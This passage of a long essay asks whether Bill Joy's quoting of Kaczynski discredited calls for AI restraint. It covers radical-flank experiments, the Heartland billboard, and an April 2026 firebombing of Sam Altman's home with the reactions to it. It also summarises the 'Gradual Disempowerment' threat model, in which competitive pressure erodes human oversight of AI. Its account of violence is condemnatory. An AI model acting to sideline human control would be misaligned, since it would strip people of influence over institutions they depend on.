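The theory of mistaken inference doesn't fit Kaczynski well, because people who concluded from his bombs that he wanted to destroy modern society were right. The risk for Joy was instead that people would think he shared Kaczynski's aims or methods. Young's *Extreme Ideas and Extreme Tactics?* describes a common assumption in studies of political violence that people with extreme preferences want extreme measures. Finney reasoned similarly in 2000, when he argued that Joy's forecast of extinction could justify a bombing campaign. Joy explicitly proposed treaties and inspections, which gave readers a reason not to draw that conclusion, but some evidently drew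 it anyway.

### Do extremists help moderates?

Sociologists call the most extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It could harm the moderates through guilt by association, or make them look reasonable by comparison. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about an activist group that had either a moderate or a radical agenda and used either peaceful or radical tactics. They then read about a second, moderate group, whose description was always the same.

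In the climate experiment, the peaceful version of the first group held marches and teach-ins. The radical version damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. These tactics made the radicals less popular, but support for the moderates was 73.2 points among participants who read about the radical version and 69.3 among those who read about the peaceful one. An experiment on animal rights gave a similar result. The gain in both experiments was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants saw the moderates as less radical by contrast and identified with them more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not change support for the moderates.

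If Joy is the moderate and Kaczynski the radical, the experiment resembles Joy's choice between quoting Kaczynski and quoting a peaceful critic such as Wiener. Based on this result, quoting Kaczynski would have made Joy's proposed treaties and oaths look slightly more reasonable. Joy's readers also encounter the radical first and the moderate soon after, as the participants did. Simpson and colleagues warn that such a short interval probably favors contrast, and that with more time, people's dislike of the radicals might worsen their view of the moderates.

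*They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained support by actively distancing themselves from radical ones. This is the closest match to Joy's essay, although Joy found some merit in part of Kaczynski's argument even as he distanced himself from him.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave 485 people in Britain a fake newspaper article about protests over a university's cuts to sustainable catering, and gave 455 Americans one about protests against fracking. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British experiment, but in the American one its only effect was to lower support for the radicals.

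Some studies have found that extreme protest harms the cause itself. In six experiments on movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion, Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff found that it made people identify less with the cause, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that blocking public transportation and damaging infrastructure reduced support for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax. Support fell further when the protest was more extreme, and a more moderate group did not benefit. This study compared extreme protest with a control condition, whereas Simpson and colleagues compared it with peaceful protest. This difference may explain part of the disagreement.

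Recent work has not settled the question. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments in which extreme protests reduced support for the protesters. In the second experiment, they also left people more concerned about climate change, and more willing to act, than moderate protests did. This resembles Kurzweil's idea that one part of the mind condemns an extremist while another wonders whether he has a point. Testori (2026), in *Do Words Matter*, found that a negative tone in press coverage had only a small effect on donations among 1,907 people, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.052).

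None of these experiments concerned AI, and the radicals in them blocked roads, broke things or threw stones, whereas Kaczynski killed people. According to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen concludes that radical action is more likely to harm moderates when it is violent. The experiments' participants also read about groups that already belonged to the same movement. Joy and Kaczynski did not, and many readers would have had no reason to connect them if Joy had not done so himself.

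### The Heartland billboard

Simpson and colleagues suggest that opponents could reverse the benefit to moderates by persuading the public that moderates and radicals are on the same side. The Heartland Institute, a libertarian think tank in Chicago that disputes mainstream climate science, tried something like this in May 2012. It showed Kaczynski's police photograph on a rented digital billboard beside an expressway near the city, with the words "I still believe in Global Warming. Do you?" It planned to feature Charles Manson and Fidel Castro next. In its announcement, Heartland conceded that not everyone who believed in global warming was a murderer or a tyrant, but it called the belief's most prominent advocates "murderers, tyrants, and madmen".

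Kaczynski's letters show that he believed in the greenhouse effect, but the evidence for warming came from thousands of scientists and did not depend on him. The billboard therefore relied purely on guilt by association, since it gave drivers none of his arguments to judge.

Heartland took the billboard down after about a day. Its president, Joseph Bast, called the billboard an experiment that had succeeded in getting attention. Some of Heartland's allies objected, and at least one speaker withdrew from its climate conference that month. Several corporate donors, including the insurer State Farm and the drinks company Diageo, ended their support. Most of the staff of its insurance program left and founded a separate think tank, the R Street Institute. Forecast the Facts, a campaign group that was urging donors to leave, put the lost funding at about $825,000.

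The billboard was not the only cause of these losses. Internal documents naming Heartland's donors had leaked in February, and General Motors' foundation had stopped giving in March. The departures also show only how donors and allies reacted. Some drivers on the expressway may have come to associate global warming with Kaczynski, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Heartland suffered partly because it had made the connection to Kaczynski itself, which looked like a smear. An opponent of relinquishment who mentioned Kaczynski would have run less risk of seeming to smear its supporters, because Joy had already quoted him in arguing for it.

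## Has Kaczynski's name been used against later calls for restraint?

Opponents of restraint have used Kaczynski's name, but clear cases are uncommon. The clearest came after his death in June 2023, when a newsletter called him an "AI doomer". Most other writers who mentioned him after 2001 wanted to use his diagnosis or dispute it. After an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive in April 2026, some officials and commentators blamed people who warn about AI, but they pointed to the suspect's own fears rather than to Kaczynski. None of these cases depends on Joy's essay, so the essay probably did little damage to later arguments for restraint.

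### Opponents who name him

In his letter to Wired in 2000, Kurzweil treated relinquishment as a matter of degree. Kaczynski, who wanted to get rid of all industrial technology, is at the far end of that scale. Joy is somewhere in the middle, and Kurzweil, who favored narrow limits, is near the other end. The scale can make Joy look like a milder Kaczynski, or it can show how much less he wanted to give up. Joy evidently stayed on good terms with Kurzweil. In a blurb for Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that their views on "the balance of promise and peril" differed but that the book called for "a continuing dialogue".

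The 2023 case was less friendly. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and a campaign group called PauseAI started in May. After Kaczynski died in June, Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old alarms about new technology, ran an essay whose title called him an "AI doomer", a mocking name for someone who expects AI to destroy humanity. The newsletter summarized his scenarios and said they would "sound very familiar" to anyone following current worries about AI.

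The current worries do sound like Kaczynski's, so the comparison is fair as history. But the label fits him badly, because he expected a bad future even if computer scientists never built intelligent machines, and he declined to guess what such machines would do. The resemblance also gives no reason to think the current worries are mistaken.

One of the newsletter's readers replied that "the ravings of the deranged" were negligible evidence either way. That reader wanted to pause AI until safety research caught up, while work on fusion reactors and organ printing continued. This is close to Joy's position, whereas Kaczynski had said it was impossible to give up the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones. Another reader wrote, "He was right, though." A third expected someone to build a monument to the Unabomber, perhaps as part of a "Green New Deal", aiming the jibe at environmentalists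 instead.

### Writers who accept the diagnosis

The Roots of Progress blogger endorsed a rebuttal of Kaczynski by Kelly, the Wired editor, but Kelly had agreed with much more of the manifesto than that rebuttal suggests. His essay *The Unabomber Was Right* appeared on The Technium in February 2009, and its title alone was apparently enough to start an argument. Boing Boing (2009), a popular blog, recommended the essay and then added a further extract because many commenters "haven't bothered to read the essay before weighing in".

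Kelly calls the whole interlocking system of technology the "technium," and he thinks Kaczynski was right that it has its own agenda. He quotes the drift argument at length and admits, "I find it hard to argue against this last section." He adds his own examples: autopilots fly aircraft, algorithms run electrical grids, and the internet would be hard to turn off if other people wanted to keep it on. He also accepts that optional technologies can become compulsory, as vaccination and sewage treatment did.

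Kelly's overall rebuttal is the one the blogger endorsed, that technology gives people more choices than it takes away. He takes the fact that people keep adopting it as "further proof that we have made the calculation". But the council in the waterworks example also approved every handover, and its votes showed only that it had counted the savings. Kelly is more persuasive about what would follow a collapse. He read the literature of people who want to end civilization and found plenty of advice on bringing it down, but hardly anything about what would replace it. That is a serious problem for Kaczynski's revolution but not for Joy, who wanted to keep civilization.

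Kelly returned to the manifesto in his book *What Technology Wants* (2010). Overcoming Bias' *What Tech Wants* reprints a passage in which he says he was "utterly dismayed" to find one of the most astute analyses of technology in the work of a murderer. A few friends and colleagues advised him not to mention the Unabomber, and he writes, "Some are deeply upset that I have."

This is the best evidence that quoting Kaczynski draws social disapproval. Kelly was an optimist about technology and could safely ignore the advice, but a critic of technology would have had more reason to take it. Kelly quoted him anyway, partly because he had found no better example of a view that many skeptics hold. In Kurzweil's book, Molly had objected to using Kaczynski as an example in this way.

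Peter Thiel, an investor who cofounded the payments company PayPal, draws on a different part of the manifesto from the passage on intelligent machines. In *Zero to One* (2014), a book of advice for people starting companies, he borrows Kaczynski's division of human goals into easy, difficult and impossible. Kaczynski thought modern society had left people with hardly any difficult goals. Thiel uses him as an example of despair about progress. He sees the same loss of faith all around him and considers it mistaken, since he believes plenty of hard problems remain for new companies to solve.

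Thiel later became much more hostile to people who want to slow technology down. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) reports that he gave lectures in San Francisco in 2025 warning of "a luddite antichrist". He knew Kaczynski's work and could have made him the villain, but he took the lectures' central figure from the Bible.

Some recent writers treat Kaczynski almost as a prophet. In *Did the Unabomber See the Singularity Coming?* (Socrates, 2025), Nikola Danaylov, who blogs as "Socrates", asks whether Kaczynski was just a murderous neo-Luddite or one of the first people to foresee the dangers of AI, and answers, "perhaps both." He calls the bombings "monstrous and inexcusable". He also equates the drift argument with the singularity, a supposed point at which technical progress outpaces human understanding. The drift argument requires only that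 machines decide well and people keep using them, not that progress ever reaches such a point. Blaze Media's *'Uncle Ted' Kaczynski?* reports that some people in technology are rethinking his legacy, and calls his predictions "scarily accurate". Editors would have little reason to put his name in headlines like these if it only repelled readers.

### The drift argument without Kaczynski

Researchers have also rebuilt the drift argument without referring to Kaczynski. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the question of why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People deliberately control these systems to some extent, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but the systems have also always depended on people. In the United States, pay for labor makes up about 60 percent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 percent,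 so an economy that ignored people would have lost most of its workers and customers.

AI could end that need. Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to companies that do not, and countries would face the same pressure from their rivals. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens, much as governments funded by oil revenue often neglect theirs. Even if every AI system followed its instructions, people as a whole could lose influence until they could no longer obtain the resources they needed to survive.

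Kulveit and colleagues supply several steps missing from the passage in Wired. Kaczynski did not explain why voters would fail to stop an elite. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them and to draft and carry out laws, and that protests would lose their force once the state could run without the protesters' cooperation. Kaczynski also assumed that people could not check the machines' decisions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they could not because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow.

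They also explain why one institution might not make up for the failure of another. If AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone with payments, citizens still have an income, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

Their remedies are nothing like Kaczynski's. They want to measure how many important decisions AI makes, require human oversight of critical ones, tax AI revenues, and make democratic institutions faster and more representative. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the benefits of evading them would be so large, and they concede that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

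The reference list of *Gradual Disempowerment* includes neither Kaczynski nor Joy, so readers can now meet the argument without hearing of the Unabomber. A simpler explanation than embarrassment is that researchers cite the literature of their own field, since the list also omits Butler, Wiener and Ellul, who carry no such stigma. The paper's discussion of existential risk goes back to a 2002 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes them as a "new class" that has emerged recently, although Butler's letter appeared more than 150 years earlier.

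### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It set fire to a gate but hurt no one. About an hour and a half later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Villalobos (2026), says he had told guards there that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. He was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" by AI and listed the names and addresses of executives and investors. It also said that he had to set an example because he was urging others to kill.

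Federal prosecutors charged the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary devices. They will treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows he wanted to change public policy, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026). He also faces a state charge of attempted murder. He has pleaded not guilty, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that his public defender told the court he was in a mental health crisis at the time and called the incident a "property crime, at best". In July a judge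 set a date for his preliminary hearing, and new details about his mental health emerged in court, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

Neither the affidavit nor the prosecutors' statement mentions Kaczynski. Months earlier Moreno-Gama had written about AI and human extinction, according to Ticong (2026), in *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. (Herbert also wrote *The White Plague*, the novel that came to Joy's mind when he thought about Kaczynski, and he probably named the revolt after Samuel Butler.)

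Moreno-Gama had also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast, referring to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Mangione admired Kaczynski's manifesto, and Saunders addressed her column to him. Kaczynski may therefore have influenced Moreno-Gama indirectly, but any such influence would have come through Mangione, not Joy.

Other incidents happened around the same time, though not all of them should be grouped together. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the house of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center, and the councilman found a note reading "No data centers". Two days after the attack, police arrested two people over gunfire near Altman's home. The Spectator reports that OpenAI said the incident had nothing to do with him, and Gizmodo reports that police soon released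 both suspects. On April 15, a man followed an employee into the lobby of Anthropic, another AI company, and told a guard that one of its executives was "going to be killed". Ellis and colleagues report that he said he was there to warn someone, and police made no arrest.

### Who took the blame

Two days after the attack on Altman's home, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) quotes him and Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney, who asked the nation to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, called some criticism of AI "not necessarily responsible" and said such ideas "do have consequences". His colleague Jason Wolfe publicly objected to lumping all critics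 together as doomers, but softened his objection after reading Lehane's remarks in full.

Commentators went further. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) accused "AI doomers" in general of "visiting violence" on technology companies, although the case concerned one man. Garry's List quoted a phrase from the protest group Stop AI about OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone" and said that a 20-year-old had read it and concluded that killing Altman was self-defense. Moreno-Gama had joined Stop AI's public forum, so he may have seen the phrase, but neither the affidavit nor the prosecutors' statement says he did.

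The critics have a point, because the document he carried repeats an argument that respectable people make, and Finney had already worried that Joy's forecast of extinction could justify violence. But the industry makes the same forecast. According to *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), people answered Krishnan by pointing out that AI executives had also warned of disaster, and Altman wrote hours after the attack that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified". Very few of the many people who have heard such warnings have attacked anyone, and a warning could be true even if it helped provoke an attack.

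Krishnan, Jenkins and Lehane do not mention Kaczynski in the remarks reporters quoted. They had no need to, because a suspect who had spent time in the forums of the groups calling for a pause was a much closer link than a resemblance to a man arrested 30 years earlier.

### How the pause groups answered

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" and described the group's connection to the suspect. He had joined its public chat server about two years before and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. PauseAI also disclosed that after the attack a moderator began deleting his messages, as part of the usual process for banning someone, but stopped when the group realized that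 investigators might need them.

In its statement, PauseAI accuses a few commentators of trying to discredit peaceful advocacy through guilt by association with "a lone individual". It does not name Kaczynski. To show that worry about AI is respectable, it cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, much as Joy turned to Einstein in his later talks. Joy had condemned Kaczynski but granted some merit to his reasoning. PauseAI shares the belief of the man accused of the attack that AI could end in extinction, but it defends that belief without discussing his reasoning.

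PauseAI had been trying for some time to avoid being linked with extreme views. Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that the group vets volunteers and tightly controls its messages for this reason. She had expelled two men for wanting to break the law in peaceful protests, and they went on to found Stop AI. Even so, she felt "really smeared" when reporters began asking her about the attack.

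Stop AI was in a more difficult position. It says Moreno-Gama asked on its forum, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" and stopped posting after being told yes. But in November 2025, OpenAI had told employees to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another of the group's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence.

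Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize "young, anxious followers" even when nobody calls for violence. Kirchner's case gives her argument some support, since he seems to have grown more extreme inside a movement whose rules forbade violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's current leaders, thinks instead that organized protest gives frightened people "something other than violence to do". Both effects could be real, and individual cases like Kirchner's cannot show which is larger.

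Other advocates of caution condemned the attack just as firmly. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), published the same day, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called violence both immoral and ineffective: "Nothing hurts your cause more." Molly takes the same view of terrorism. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* says that violence conflicts with the group's objectives and, more importantly, is morally wrong. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, was less sure that the attack would hurt the cause. He told Duffy that radical outbursts can make moderates more credible, and that the movement was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticized its fringe. The experiments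 on radical flanks are consistent with either result.

### What researchers on extremism say

Researchers who study political violence are the most likely to mention Kaczynski in connection with AI, since he is part of their subject. Abrams, a fellow at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, quotes the opening of Kaczynski's manifesto just before describing the attack on Altman's home. Abrams argues that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply, and compares them to followers of the Islamic State. Most of the frightening statements in Abrams's article come from the industry, including Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic, so Abrams is not using Kaczynski to discredit campaigners for a pause.

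Kaczynski is an awkward example for this argument. The sentence Abrams quotes describes a disaster that had already happened, and in his letters Kaczynski was less worried than Joy about a coming physical catastrophe. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times. If almost none of them turn violent, the belief alone is a poor predictor of violence. Abrams advises basing talk about AI on "facts and not fear". This helps with exaggeration, but an accurate description of a grave danger would still be frightening.

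The experts in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) blame enthusiasts instead. They think people become desperate when they hear that AI is certain to arrive and disrupt their lives. If they are right, Kurzweil's kind of confidence is part of the problem, along with Joy's kind of alarm.

Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on the subject, *Stop the Machines*, thinks the attack on Altman's home was one step in a quiet escalation over about 15 years. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) describes attacks on people who represent technology and on the equipment it needs. In early 2026, a group that had sabotaged Tesla left thousands of people in Berlin without electricity. Most such attacks get little attention because few kill anyone.

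Kaczynski has directly influenced this milieu. A few days before the attack in San Francisco, police in Rome detained an anarcho-primitivist, someone who wants to abolish civilization, for allegedly planning terrorist acts inspired by Kaczynski. The suspect reportedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers. Nobody knows how common such cases are. Lubrano writes that no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks exists, and that existing databases often misclassify these attacks. Even Kaczynski has frequently been listed as an environmentalist.

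Lubrano distinguishes people who want to eradicate technology by force from those who want AI regulated or paused, and warns officials against treating the second group as a security threat. He told Goldman that it is easy to "conflate all of these groups", and he thinks that ignoring or repressing peaceful critics would help extremists recruit. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives the same warning. It notes that the Luddites first asked for negotiation and regulation, and that some began breaking machines only after those efforts repeatedly failed.

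### Did Joy's quotation cause any of this?

If critics mentioned Joy when they likened supporters of a pause to the Unabomber, that would suggest that Joy's quotation, rather than Kaczynski's general notoriety, was to blame. A rise in such comparisons after March 2000 would also be evidence for this. An experiment could test the claim more directly by giving some people Joy's essay with the passage and others the essay without it, then asking both groups about relinquishment. No one seems to have run such an experiment.

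The available evidence suggests that Joy's essay was not the source of these uses of Kaczynski's name. The teasing described in Fifth Estate came four years before the essay, and the Heartland billboard was about global warming, a subject on which the essay had no influence. Kelly quotes the drift argument alongside sentences from other parts of the manifesto, so he must have read more than Joy's excerpt. The Roots of Progress blogger found the passage in Kelly's essay. Pessimists Archive places it under Kaczynski's own heading, "The Future", rather than Kurzweil's.

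Joy may still have had some effect. Kelly worked for the magazine that published Joy's essay and could easily have first read the passage there. The essay also linked Kaczynski with intelligent machines, when most people knew him as a bomber who hated modern life in general. Kelly's friends told him to leave the Unabomber out, and other writers may have received the same advice and followed it, which would leave no record of the stigma. But the bombings alone would have been reason enough for that advice.

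Relinquishment also faced many other obstacles, such as commercial interest and rivalry between governments. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the technological developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better answer. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply to Joy, Max More pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread despite being terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He did not expect six billion people, many of whom badly needed the medical and material benefits, to read the Dalai Lama and accept Joy's plan. He thought relinquishment would be a "utopian fantasy" without enforcement and a "frightening dystopia" with it. Both objections would have been just as strong if Joy had quoted Wiener instead of Kaczynski.

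The open letter of March 2023 is a rough comparison. It did not quote Kaczynski, and it asked for much less than Joy had, only a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. AI companies did not pause. The reputation Joy had helped give such calls could in theory have hurt the letter too, but competition among the companies is enough to explain the result.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that polls show a majority of Americans are now pessimistic about the future impact of AI. This would be hard to explain if Kaczynski had made doubts about intelligent machines disreputable. But most of these people are worried about jobs and human relationships, so the polls are weaker evidence of support for the kind of restraint Joy proposed.
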